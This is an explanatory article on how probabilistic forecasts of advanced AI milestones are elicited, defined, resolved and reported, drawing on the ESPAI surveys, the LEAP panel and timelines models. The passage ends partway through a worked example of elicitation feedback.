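# Eliciting and publishing probabilistic forecasts of advanced AI

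## What a probabilistic AI forecast is and who produces them

A probabilistic AI forecast states how likely a development in artificial intelligence is, usually by a given date. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023, and the pooled answers gave a 10% chance by 2027, and a 50% chance by 2047, that unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. People in the field call forecasts of dates "timelines" and the capability or event being dated a "milestone". The best-known milestone is artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work, though forecasters define it in many ways. Other forecasts concern outcomes, such as the chance that advanced AI turns out very badly for humanity.

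### Reading a forecast distribution

A forecast distribution is the set of probabilities that one source gives to every possible arrival date for a milestone, including "never". A statement such as "50% by 2047" is one point on the curve of this distribution. As an invented example, suppose a forecaster at the start of 2027 divides 100 percentage points among the periods in which some milestone might arrive.

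| Period | Chance of arrival in the period | Chance of arrival by its end |
|---|---|---|
| 2027–2031 | 15% | 15% |
| 2032–2036 | 25% | 40% |
| 2037–2041 | 15% | 55% |
| 2042–2046 | 10% | 65% |
| 2047–2056 | 13% | 78% |
| 2057–2076 | 12% | 90% |
| After 2076, or never | 10% | 100% |

The right-hand column is a running total, which is what a graph of "probability by year X" plots. If the probability is spread evenly within each period, the total passes 10% in 2030, passes 50% in 2040 and reaches 90% at the end of 2076. These dates are quantiles, and the 50% quantile, 2040, is the median forecast. The mode, or most likely date, comes from the middle column. It falls in 2032–2036, which has a 25% probability, more than any other five-year period.

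So the mode falls some years before the median. The mode is the period when the cumulative probability rises fastest, and the median is the date when it reaches 50%. By the end of 2036 the fastest rise is over, but the cumulative probability is only 40%, so the median comes later. AI forecasts are often right-skewed like this, with a long tail of later dates, because the milestone cannot arrive before today but its delay has no upper limit. The invented forecaster could truthfully say both that 2032–2036 is the most likely period for the milestone to arrive and that it will probably not have arrived by the end of 2036.

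The mean is a poor summary of a distribution with this shape, because "never" has no date to average and a few very remote dates can raise the result a lot. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) asked respondents by what year they saw a 50% chance of machines that could carry out most human professions, and accepted any year from 2012 to 5000. The median answer was 2040. The mean was 2081, even after Müller and Bostrom excluded everyone who answered "never".

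The mode and median also differ in real forecasts. In 2020, 14 users of LessWrong, a web forum with a long-standing interest in AI, posted their curves for human-level AI in one thread. The organisers combined the curves, giving more weight to comments with more votes. According to *Reflections on AI timelines forecasting thread*, the combined median was June 2047 and the most likely date November 2033.

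Confusing the mode with the median has caused public misunderstanding. *AI 2027* is a scenario of very fast AI progress that the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published in April 2025. By then the median of its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, was 2028, but *Introducing AI 2027* explained that the team kept the story in 2027 because that was still his mode and because changing it would have been annoying. Other forecasters on the project had medians further from 2027. Schwarz, in *Superhuman coding in AI 2027 not so fast*, listed medians of 2028, 2030 and 2033 for AI that outdoes human programmers, although all the models behind the scenario had 2027 among their most likely years. Some months later the Washington Post compared the old mode with Kokotajlo's newer median, which the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026)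 lists among the errors in press coverage. Kokotajlo's median for AGI had indeed moved from 2028 to December 2030, but part of the apparent delay came from comparing a mode with a median.

### What the numbers are for

People use these forecasts to decide what to prepare for and how fast. Convergence Analysis, a research group, argued in a 2024 overview that the arrival date of advanced AI largely determines which threats people will face from it and which responses suit those threats. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research institute RAND, advises governments to treat AI forecasts as defence planners treat contingencies, preparing for plausible and grave events without first agreeing on the odds. The early end of a distribution may matter more to such planners than its middle. For example, an agency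 that needs three years to build up its testing staff should care about the 10% chance by 2030 in the invented table, whatever the median. Individuals also plan around forecasts. In February 2024 Kokotajlo wrote that he expected to need money within three years, because he put the chance of AGI by about then at 50%.

Words like "soon" and "likely" are too vague to convey a probability. Two people who both call AGI "likely this century" may differ by 40 percentage points without knowing it. Convergence Analysis quotes the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton as saying in 2023 that general-purpose AI "may be 20 years away or less". Someone who gave it a 10% chance by 2043 could say this, and so could someone who gave it 90%. In 2022, Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy, gave numerical probabilities of 15% by 2030, 35% by 2036, 50% by 2040 and 60% by 2050. A reader can dispute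 one of these figures without disputing the others.

The LessWrong thread gave some evidence that this matters in practice. Contributors used a tool that made them assign a probability to every interval up to 2100, so readers could identify the specific belief that surprised them, such as one participant's 30% probability that the world would settle into a stable state that rules out AGI before 2100. Complete curves also let people calculate where two forecasters differ most and propose a bet on that range.

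Numerical forecasts also show when forecasters change their minds. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for the full automation of coding moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. Readers could not have seen this change if he had said only "soon" both times. Once the forecast date has passed, a probability can also help show how accurate the forecaster was.

A numerical forecast may not be carefully reasoned, however. In *Forecasting thread existential risk*, a companion discussion, one contributor posted a forecast and asked readers to give it very little weight, explaining that they were not an experienced forecaster, had used quick methods and had borrowed partly from other people's forecasts. Such borrowing matters when counting how many forecasters agree, because ten who have read one another's forecasts provide less evidence than ten who have not.

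### Four kinds of forecast

Surveys ask many people, usually AI researchers, the same short list of questions. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, runs the largest series, the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), among researchers who have published at leading AI venues. Its strength is that it shows how widely opinion varies among people who know the technology first-hand, but these people may not be good at forecasting. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) justifies building a model partly on the grounds that most experts do not seem to have thought much about when AGI will arrive.

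A panel or tournament works with fewer people and asks more of them. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which specialists debated superforecasters, people with top records in earlier forecasting contests. The institute now questions a standing group, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). Looser versions include Metaculus, a website where anyone can enter predictions, which the site combines and later scores, and Samotsvety, a small team whose members earned their places through strong results on such platforms. The AI Digest runs a yearly survey about the near future of AI. Its one-year horizon lets people learn quickly who was right, and Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyzes one year's answers.

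Individual forum writers, bloggers and AI researchers also publish their own probability curves, or a few points from them, often with an essay explaining their reasons. These forecasts give the reader one coherent line of argument, which an average of 2,778 people's answers cannot, but they also reflect one person's blind spots. They may include only a few points. Holden Karnofsky, who helped to found Open Philanthropy, gave three in 2021: more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. He gave no date for 90%, so readers who want one have to guess it.

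The fourth product, a timelines model, is a set of equations that yields a date for the milestone from inputs such as the growth of computing power. Since nobody knows the inputs exactly, the modeller gives each a range. A computer draws values from the ranges, works out the date, and repeats this many times, and the spread of the resulting dates is the forecast distribution. Three organisations do much of this work:

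- The AI Futures Project publishes the AI Futures Model, which anyone can adjust on a website.
- METR, which measures what AI systems can do, supplies one of that model's main data series and has built a leaner rival. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) has 8 parameters against the other's 33.
- Epoch AI collects data on computing power and other inputs to AI, and has produced models of its own.

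A forecaster's own view can differ from the output of a model they helped build. In December 2025 the AI Futures Model, with inputs chosen by its co-author Eli Lifland, gave a median of late 2030 for the full automation of coding. Lifland's own median was mid-2032, mainly to allow for mistakes in the model and for shortages of training data, which the model leaves out. A forecast that includes such corrections is called an all-things-considered forecast. Lifland's was heavily skewed toward later dates, with a 10th percentile of mid-2027, five years before the median, and a 90th percentile of 2085, more than fifty years after it.

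In January 2023 Epoch AI gathered forecasts of all these types and reduced them to the same three quantiles. The table gives one example of each type.

| Kind | Example | 10% | Median | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | AI Impacts survey, 2022 | 2029 | 2059 | 2148 |
| Panel or team | Samotsvety, eight forecasters | 2024 | 2043 | 2104 |
| One person | Ajeya Cotra, 2022 | 2026 | 2040 | 2077 |
| Timelines model | Cotra's "biological anchors", 2020 | 2031 | 2052 | after 2100 |

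The rows are not strictly comparable, because the sources used somewhat different milestones and Epoch AI fitted a smooth curve where a source had given only a few points. Still, in all four rows the range after the median is longer than the range before it. Cotra's two medians differ by twelve years. Between the model and the personal forecast, Cotra adopted a less demanding definition of transformative AI and came to think it more likely that enlarging existing systems would be enough to reach it.

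### From polls to models

The oldest surveys counted opinions and did not ask for probabilities. Müller and Bostrom trace them back to the early 1970s, when the AI researcher Donald Michie asked 67 British and American computer scientists how many years it would take to reach "intelligence at adult human level". At a conference at Dartmouth College in 2006, organisers asked when machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Of 123 answers, 41% were "more than 50 years" and another 41% "never". These percentages are shares of respondents and do not measure how sure any respondent was, so the 41% who answered "never" do not imply a 41% chance that it will never happen.

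Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom changed the question at a conference in 2011 by asking each of 35 respondents for the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of advanced AI. Müller and Bostrom used the same format in 2012 and 2013 and received 170 replies from four groups of experts, with median answers of 2022, 2040 and 2075. AI Impacts began its much larger series of surveys in 2016.

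In 2020 individuals and modellers became more prominent. Ajeya Cotra circulated the model in the last row of the table for comment in *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), warning that many of the numbers were still in flux. The LessWrong thread of the same year gave amateurs a common template. The XPT followed in 2022. By then forecasters were moving to earlier dates, some by a great deal. Sarma and colleagues report that the Metaculus median for AGI went from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026, using a definition of AGI that is easier to meet than many others.

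Over the past two years, several groups have published forecasts that they revise on a schedule. The Forecasting Research Institute released the first LEAP results in November 2025, the AI Futures Model came out in December, and METR's smaller model followed in February 2026. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) added two more ways of estimating when AI will take over coding, one based on how much AI speeds up programmers and the other on AI companies' revenue. The update also clarifies, where earlier versions were vague, that its dates assume AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down.

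## Defining the event and deciding how it will be judged

A probabilistic forecast means little until the forecaster has defined the event. Advanced AI is hard to define as an event because no single observation marks the arrival of human-level machines. AI researchers have given answers several decades apart to questions with seemingly minor differences in wording.

### Every task or every occupation

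The best-documented case comes from the ESPAI, in which AI Impacts asked some researchers about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and others about full automation of labour (FAOL). HLMI arrives when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. FAOL arrives when, for any occupation, people could build machines that do the work better and more cheaply than human workers. Both definitions exclude advantages that come simply from being human, such as eligibility for a jury, and include the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption."

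In the 2023 survey, the pooled answers gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2047 and of full automation of labor (FAOL) by 2116, although the two milestones sound nearly the same. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports a gap of more than sixty years in every survey wave it compares.

| Survey | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of FAOL | Gap |
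|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

If anything, full automation of labor should come before HLMI. An occupation is a bundle of tasks, or one complicated task, so machines that can do every task can do every job. In the essay *High-Level Machine Intelligence and Full Automation of Labor*, a former AI Impacts employee recalls that Katja Grace originally meant "task" in this very broad sense, which would make HLMI the harder of the two milestones.

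Differences between the respondents cannot easily explain the gap. AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, so the 1,714 people who forecast HLMI and the 774 who forecast FAOL should have held much the same views. The remaining explanations are the questions themselves and whatever came before them in the survey. Grace and colleagues say they do not know the cause, but they and the essay suggest several possibilities.

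One possible explanation for the gap is a clause that appears only in the HLMI question, which told respondents to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". Respondents estimating when FAOL would arrive could allow for wars and other catastrophes. But this would explain the gap only if they expected a disruption that set AI back by decades, and the essay's author doubts that most respondents read the wording so closely.

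Respondents may also have dated FAOL by when firms would replace their workers, although the survey told them to think about feasibility. Professional readers such as Sarma and colleagues make this mistake too, describing the FAOL estimate as requiring economic deployment as well as capability, which contradicts the survey's definition. But if adoption explains the whole gap, the researchers were predicting that employers would keep hiring people for half a century or more after machines could do any job better and more cheaply.

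A third possible explanation is that the word "task" may have made some respondents picture only mental work, or only short, well-specified work, whereas "occupation" brings in manual skill and vague responsibilities. The preceding questions could have strengthened this impression. Before estimating a date for HLMI, people estimated dates for four tasks drawn from a list of 39, which included folding laundry and writing a high-school history essay. Before estimating a date for FAOL, they did the same for four occupations (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher) and then had to think of a job that would be among the last to be automated. Researchers gave later dates for surgeons and AI researchers than for any of the listed tasks, so the FAOL group had harder examples in mind. The essay leans towards an explanation of this kind, and suggests checking whether people who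 happened to be given harder example tasks also gave later dates for HLMI.

The figure of 2116 also deserves less trust than 2047. Half of the respondents gave probabilities only for dates up to about fifty years ahead, and the rest were read off a fitted curve. That curve always reaches 100% eventually, even if the respondent suspects that the milestone will never arrive. FAOL's median also moved 28 years later between 2016 and 2022, then 48 years earlier in a single year. Wording still matters at the early end of the curves, where people were answering about years they could picture, but the 10% dates were 2027 for HLMI and 2037 for FAOL, a gap of ten years rather than 69.

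Most people who cite the survey mention only the HLMI result. A reader who saw only the FAOL result would conclude that AI researchers expect human-level machines next century or perhaps never.

### Choices in writing a definition

The Forecasting Research Institute has faced the same problem with LEAP, its standing panel. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a "rapid progress" scenario for the end of 2030. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports on a question about AGI. The table compares these two milestones with the pair from the ESPAI.

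| Milestone | What AI must be able to do | Cost limit | Must it be on the market? | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | Every task, better than human workers | Below the cost of human workers | No | None named |
| FAOL | Every occupation, better than human workers | Below the cost of human workers | No | None named |
| LEAP "rapid progress" | Match or beat the best people in most fields, including housework and factory work | No more than a 2025 professional's pay for the same time | No | Panel vote in December 2030 |
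| LEAP AGI | In every mainly non-physical occupation, beat a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks | Up to five times the cost of equivalent human labour | Yes | Majority of the panel |

Under a strict definition such as HLMI, a single task that AI can't do, anywhere in the economy, delays the milestone, so forecasters have to guess which task will be hardest. LEAP's AGI definition lets AI fail at a tenth of the tasks in each occupation and excludes physical work, which makes the date depend less on robotics. It also compares AI with professionals as they performed in 2025, so the standard doesn't rise as professionals start using better AI.

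The cost clause can move a date by years, and a forecaster who ignores it is answering a question about ability alone. Suppose an AI system does a lawyer's work at five times the lawyer's cost. It passes LEAP's cost test but fails HLMI's. If the cost of running it halves every year, it will match the lawyer's cost in a little over two years. If the cost hardly falls, the two milestones could be a long time apart.

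Because of the market clause, a model that met every other part of LEAP's AGI definition would not count if its developer used it only internally.

Some forecasts also depend on assumptions about the rest of the world, such as the ESPAI's clause that science continues undisrupted or the AI Futures Project's assumption that no government slows AI down (section 1). These assumptions let people forecast the technology without also forecasting politics and war, but the result is a conditional forecast. Suppose someone gives HLMI a 50% chance by 2047 if science continues undisrupted, and also sees a 10% chance of a disruption that would delay it past that year. Their overall probability is 0.9 × 50%, or 45%. A planner needs this overall figure, but cannot work it out unless someone also asks forecasters how likely such a disruption is. The clause should also define what counts as a disruption,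 because people could reasonably disagree on whether a strict licensing law for AI is a "major negative disruption".

Improving the wording of a question that has been asked for years can make new answers hard to compare with earlier ones. A group that repeated the ESPAI in 2019 reworded many questions, including the definition of HLMI, and AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) warns that much of the resulting data is not directly comparable with the other waves. AI Impacts has kept its own wording almost unchanged. According to its *FAQ* on the survey's methods, the team tests questions by having people think aloud as they answer, and keeps several versions of some questions to measure how much the wording matters. The gap between the HLMI and FAOL forecasts is visible only because AI Impacts kept asking both questions.

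### Who decides whether it has happened

A published measurement can settle some questions. LEAP panelists forecast the best score that any AI model would reach on FrontierMath, a set of unpublished mathematics problems, and the rules name Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, as the source. Under those rules, if Epoch AI stops publishing scores, the institute will decide with help from at least three experts from outside the panel. If someone changes the problems, it will commission a test on the original set. If problems have leaked into a model's training data and raised its score substantially, the institute may adjust or disqualify the result.

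Even a carefully drafted question can be ambiguous. Murphy and colleagues dropped a question about AI in school classrooms from their analysis because forecasters had read it in opposite ways. A question's background information can also be wrong or go out of date. Panelists forecasting the share of US working hours that would involve generative AI saw a current figure of 2%, but a later version of the same source implied about 4%.

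Countable thresholds make broader events easier to judge. For *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked panelists for the probability that an AI-driven event would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The median expert answered 62%. Deaths and dollars are fairly easy to count, but people may still disagree about whether AI drove the event.

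No such measurement exists for "rapid progress" or AGI. For events of this kind, LEAP uses a later vote. In December 2030, the institute will ask the panel, or a similar group of experts, which of three scenarios best matches the progress of AI capabilities by then: slow, moderate or rapid. In 2025, panelists were forecasting the result of that vote. If LEAP no longer exists or its membership has changed a lot, the institute will recruit a new panel with the original mix of 40% computer scientists, 35% policy specialists, 15% people from industry and 10% economists.

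This arrangement gives the institute an outcome to score forecasts against, so it can pay panelists for accuracy. The drawback is that panelists forecast what other experts will say about AI, which may differ from what AI will be like. The institute told panelists that it would never resolve another question, on how AI's impact by 2040 will compare with that of electricity or agriculture, because the judgement is inherently subjective. It offered prizes for well-explained answers instead.

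### How a vote share became a probability

The institute asked LEAP panelists "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each scenario, so their answers were predicted shares of votes. But when the first LEAP report came out on 10 November 2025, it presented the answers as probabilities of the scenarios themselves, stating that the average expert saw a 23% chance that the world in 2030 would most closely resemble the rapid scenario and a 28% chance for the slow one.

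Yarrow Bouchard raised the problem that month in a forum post, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), with an analogy from elections. If a forecaster expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote, nobody can tell from this whether the forecaster gives the candidate a 70% or a 90% chance of winning. The blogger titotal then set out the error in more detail and distinguished three questions that are easy to confuse:

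- How likely is rapid progress?
- How likely is it that "rapid" will be the panel's most common choice?
- What share of the panel will choose "rapid"?

The institute had asked for the share. A footnote in its report described the probabilities of the panel's choice, and the main text presented the answer as the probability of rapid progress.

A little algebra shows how far apart the answers can be. Let *p* be a panelist's probability of rapid progress, *a* the share of the panel that they expect to vote "rapid" if it happens, and *b* the share that they expect to vote "rapid" even if it does not. The share they should expect on average is

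*p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b*.

Suppose *a* is 80%. If the panelist thinks nobody will vote "rapid" by mistake (*b* = 0), an expected share of 23% means *p* is about 29%. If the panelist thinks a fifth of the panel will vote "rapid" whatever happens (*b* = 20%), the same 23% means *p* is 5%. Nobody can recover *p* from the expected share without knowing the panelist's estimates of *a* and *b*.

The share equals the probability only when the panel is certain to be unanimous and right (*a* = 100% and *b* = 0). Even then, the panelist has to know to give an average. Bouchard's example was asking what percentage of volcanologists in 2050 will say that a particular volcano has erupted. Nearly all of them will say so if it has, and nearly none if it has not, so a person who puts the chance of an eruption at 51% might sensibly answer 100%. But LEAP scores single-number estimates by squared error,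 and under that rule 51% has the best expected score. Few people would work this out in the middle of a long survey. titotal thought it likely that many panelists had simply given their own probability of rapid progress, and one superforecaster on the panel said he had done so. The 23% therefore probably mixes answers to different questions.

One co-author replied to Bouchard that the vote made it possible to reward accuracy, and defended presenting the results as probabilities as long as the text made clear that they concerned the best-matching scenario. By 2 December the institute had changed the sentence to state that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario. The new wording fits the question, but readers cannot learn from it what the panelists believed about AI. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* had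 followed the old reading, presenting the figure as the odds that experts gave to the technology leaders' timeline.

Bouchard also complained that the scenarios include no option for stagnation, which might lead panelists to treat a good deal of progress as the minimum. Even the slow scenario includes robots that can load a dishwasher in some homes and AI that can do about half of all eight-hour freelance programming jobs. The co-author replied that any slower world would count as the slow scenario under the "best matching" wording, that more scenarios would make the survey longer, and that some people thought the slow scenario had already arrived. This is a fair defence of the vote as a way of sorting outcomes, but the list of scenarios may still have raised people's forecasts. The institute could test this by giving a random half of the panel a list that includes stagnation.

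### Working through LEAP's AGI question

In April and May 2026 the institute used a vote again, with better wording. It asked how likely it is that a majority of the panel will agree, before 2100, that AGI exists under the definition in the table above. A majority will either agree by then or not, so the answer is a probability. The institute then asked in which year this would happen, if it happens.

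The median expert gave an 80% chance of such agreement before 2100. Assuming it comes, the median answers were a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying each of these by 80% gives the overall chance by that date.

| By | Chance if agreement comes before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| End of 2099 | 100% | 80% |

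The overall median is the year when the right-hand column reaches 50%, which requires the middle column to reach 62.5%. If the probability is spread evenly between 2050 and 2065, this happens around 2057 or 2058. The Forecasting Research Institute nonetheless headed its summary with a median forecast that AGI "will occur by 2050", leaving out the condition. A footnote to the same summary defines AGI as AI that exceeds top human performance on most non-physical work, while the main text uses the 90th-percentile professional as the standard.

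The multiplication is only approximate, because the median expert on one part of the question may not be the median expert on the other.

| Expert | Agreement before 2100 | By 2050, if it comes | Overall chance by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 20% | 16% |
| B | 90% | 50% | 45% |
| C | 30% | 90% | 27% |
| Median | 80% | 50% | 27% |

Multiplying the medians gives 40%, but the median of the experts' individual overall probabilities is 27%. Expert C, who thinks AGI will come soon or not at all, causes much of the difference. The institute could avoid the problem by multiplying each person's two answers before taking the median.

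LEAP's 2050 is also close to the ESPAI's 2047 for HLMI partly by accident. The ESPAI date covers physical work, which the LEAP date leaves out. It also assumes that science continues without disruption and comes from curves that always reach 100%. The LEAP date applies only if a majority recognises AGI before 2100, and it is a forecast of when experts will agree that AGI exists, which could be some years after the system goes on sale.

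### A checklist for a usable question

- Describe what the AI system must do, in which kinds of work, how reliably, and compared with which people in which year.
- Give a cost limit, or state that cost does not matter.
- Choose between "possible", "on the market" and "in wide use", and pick a name for the milestone that fits the choice.
- List any assumptions about war, regulation or a deliberate slowdown, and ask separately how likely they are to hold.
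- Name the deadline, the source of evidence, the judge and a substitute for each in case it disappears.
- If a panel will judge, ask forecasters for their own probability of the event as well as their forecast of the vote.
- Leave room for "never", and if the date question is conditional, publish the overall probabilities beside the conditional ones.
- Have a few people think aloud while answering, then give a random part of the sample a second wording.
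- Keep the wording fixed between rounds. When a change is unavoidable, run the old and new versions side by side once.
- Report the result in the terms of the question that people answered, including in headlines.

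## Getting a probability curve from one person

Hardly anyone has a probability ready for every future year, so researchers ask a person for a few judgements and fit a curve to them. The same person's curve may be quite different depending on which judgements they give.

### Four ways to ask

| Format | The question | What the person supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed years | How likely is the milestone within 10, 20 and 50 years? | Three probabilities |
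| Fixed probabilities | In how many years will there be a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of it? | Three dates |
| Bins | How would you divide 100 percentage points among these periods? | A probability for every period |
| Drawn curve | What does your "probability by year X" line look like? | The whole shape |

A perfectly consistent person would give the same curve whether asked for probabilities at fixed years or years at fixed probabilities, but real people make mistakes with both. In the 2023 ESPAI, Grace and colleagues found 196 respondents who gave lower probabilities for later dates, which is inconsistent because anything that happens within 10 years also happens within 20. Seven of them gave fixed-year answers that added up to 100%, so they had probably treated the three dates as bins. Some people who were asked for a number of years typed a calendar year such as 2033, and others wrote "never"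 or "infinity", which AI Impacts converted to 100 million years. Müller and Bostrom handled "never" more neatly by putting a box for it beside the list of years.

Very remote dates can distort an average more than extreme probabilities can, because probabilities stop at 100%. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) asked members of the public to guess how the public would answer questions about whether AI systems will have experiences. Among those who guessed a year, the median was 2050 and the mean was 2118. Among those who guessed a probability for a set date, the median was 40% and the mean was 44%.

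Bins make a person account for all 100 points, including the share for "later or never". But people tend to spread probability too evenly over whatever periods they see, so someone who sees six bins before 2050 and one after may well give an earlier forecast than someone who sees one before and six after. The blog Healthcare Economist lists this bias, the range-frequency compromise, among the reasons why even experts judge probabilities badly.

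Drawing a curve is quick, and the result shows the whole forecast at once. But a person can draw a smooth hump because it looks right, without having any particular belief about the years it covers.

### Fixed years give later forecasts

AI Impacts compared the two survey formats by randomly assigning half of its respondents to fixed years and half to fixed probabilities. Each person kept the same format throughout to avoid confusion. In 2023, the fixed-probability group gave a 50% chance of HLMI within 17 years (by 2040), and the fixed-year group gave a 50% chance within 34 years (by 2057). The journal version of the paper, which Grace and colleagues published in 2025, reports that fixed years also produced later forecasts in 2016 and 2022. The well-known date of 2047 comes from giving both formats equal weight.

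The difference appears in the raw answers, before anyone fits a curve. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) lists the median response to each of the six HLMI questions.

| Fixed years | Median answer | Fixed probabilities | Median answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 10 years | 10% | 10% chance | 5 years |
| Within 20 years | 30% | 50% chance | 20 years |
| Within 40 years | 50% | 90% chance | 50 years |

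Twenty years ahead, one group's median answers amount to a 50% chance and the other's to 30%. (The last date is 40 years instead of the usual 50 because AI Impacts repeated a mistake from an earlier survey to keep the results comparable.) The effect also appears for much more concrete milestones. When AI Impacts asked how likely it was that machines could replace retail salespeople by 2043, the median answer was 50%. When it asked other respondents for the year by which the chance would reach 50%, about 85% named 2043 or earlier.

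Grace and colleagues do not know which format is more accurate, and the cause of the difference between them is unclear. Naming dates 10, 20 and 50 years away may suggest that those dates are sensible ones to consider, which would pull some people's forecasts later. Asking for the year with a 90% chance implies that there is one, which may pull forecasts earlier. AI Impacts could test the first idea by asking some respondents about dates 5, 10 and 20 years away. The survey also used both formats for shorter-range tasks, and those forecasts could help show which format is more accurate as the dates pass.

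Until then, anyone comparing two AI forecasts should check how each forecaster was questioned, since a gap of 17 years can come from the format alone. A survey that gives each person one format can measure this effect but can't resolve it for any respondent. An interviewer can question the same person in both formats and then ask which answer they believe.

### The structured interview

Managers of large engineering projects, including nuclear installations, often need estimates for which there are no data, and academics have developed structured interviews to get them from experts. The statisticians Tony O'Hagan and Jeremy Oakley designed one set of methods, the Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF), for groups, but it needs only trivial changes for a single expert. Oakley's *Expert elicitation* describes two challenges: helping the expert consider uncertainty without being far too confident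 or too hesitant, and building a full distribution from a few simple judgements.

Dstl's *The probabilistic elicitation of subjective data* (2014), a guide from the British government's defence laboratory, explains a Sheffield technique called bisection. Applied to the arrival of an AI milestone, it would go roughly like this:

1. The expert sets the range, from the earliest feasible date to the latest.
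2. The expert picks the median, a date that the milestone is equally likely to come before or after.
3. The expert splits the period before the median into two equally likely parts, which gives the lower quartile, the 25% date. The interviewer can ask where the split would have to be for the expert to be equally happy betting £10 on either part.
4. The expert does the same for the period after the median, which gives the 75% date.
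5. The interviewer checks that the expert finds all four periods equally likely, and the expert adjusts the dates if not.
6. The interviewer fits a curve and reads back its 5% and 95% dates. The expert considers why the milestone is unlikely to come so early or so late, and makes further changes if necessary.

The guide needs two corrections for AI dates. First, it recommends getting the median by asking for the "most likely" value, to avoid confusing the expert. This works only if the distribution is symmetrical, and AI forecasts seldom are. Second, bisection works only if there is a date to find. An expert who thinks the milestone may never arrive should first give a probability for that, then go through the steps assuming it does arrive.

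Asking for the extremes first guards against anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to the first number one thinks of. An expert who starts with a best guess of 2040 may build a range by going a few years either way. Starting with the extremes makes the expert imagine how the milestone could come surprisingly early or late before settling on a best guess. Sarma and colleagues list anchoring among the limitations of expert surveys.

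The questions are about medians and quartiles because people judge the middle of a distribution better than its tails. Dstl describes a 1961 experiment in which an audience saw grids of 400 red and blue squares for a few seconds each and estimated the share of red. In this and similar experiments, the average estimate was usually within 5% of the truth. People do worse with very unlikely values, partly because they can think of few comparable events. Dstl admits that the people in these experiments could see a sample, unlike an expert in an interview. The research is still a reason to ask for the 25% and 75% dates, as the Forecasting Research Institute did for AGI, rather than the 10% and 90% dates that AI Impacts uses.

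Changing the questions can reduce overconfidence, which here means giving ranges that are too narrow. Overcoming Bias' *How To Survey Confidence* quotes a study in which experts gave a realistic lower limit, a realistic upper limit and a best guess, and only then said how confident they were that the range contained the answer. Ranges with 80% confidence contained the truth 68.1% of the time, a substantial improvement on earlier studies but still well short of 80%. If people forecasting AI were equally overconfident, the milestone would arrive outside the range between their 10% and 90% dates about a third of the time, instead of a fifth. *More-Or-Less Elicitation* reports four experiments with a method that avoids asking for values directly. The method greatly reduced overconfidence compared with eight direct methods, including in a forecasting task.

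Surveys are more likely to leave out the feedback step than any other. Respondents to the ESPAI typed numbers into boxes and, as Adamczewski points out, never saw the curves that AI Impacts fitted to their answers. One person gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%, and that person would probably have objected to it.

Software now makes feedback easy to give. SHELF's *Tools to Support the Sheffield Elicitation Framework* fits several kinds of curve and displays the percentiles they imply. MATCH's *Uncertainty Elicitation Tool*, a web page based on the same methods, accepts quartiles, probabilities or virtual chips that the user places in bins. O'Hagan praises MATCH in *SHELF* for letting users see the curve change as they change their judgements.

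### A worked example of feedback

Suppose a person gives a milestone a 10% chance within 5 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 80. The median is four times the 10% date, and the 90% date is four times the median. Equal ratios like these suit a lognormal curve, in which the logarithm of the waiting time follows the normal bell curve. The probability of arrival within *t* years is then

P(*t*) = Φ((ln *t* − ln 20) / σ),

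where Φ is the cumulative probability of the standard normal distribution and σ is the spread. The standard normal distribution reaches 90% at 1.28, so σ = ln 4 / 1.28, or about 1.08. The curve passes through all three answers and supplies the probabilities that the person did not give.

| Probability | Years from now |
|---|---|
| 5% | 3.4 |
| 10% | 5 |
| 25% | 9.6 |
| 50% | 20 |
| 75% | 41 |
| 90% | 80 |
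| 95% | 119 |

This curve peaks only about six years from now. An interviewer who followed Dstl's wording and asked for the most likely date might have heard "six years" and recorded it as the median.

For 10 years the formula gives Φ(−0.64), or about 26%. The interviewer now asks directly how likely the milestone is within 10 years, and the person answers 15%. If the curve is to keep its smooth lognormal shape, one of the answers has to change, and there are several ways to do it:

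- The person accepts 26%, having underestimated how much probability the other answers put on the first decade.
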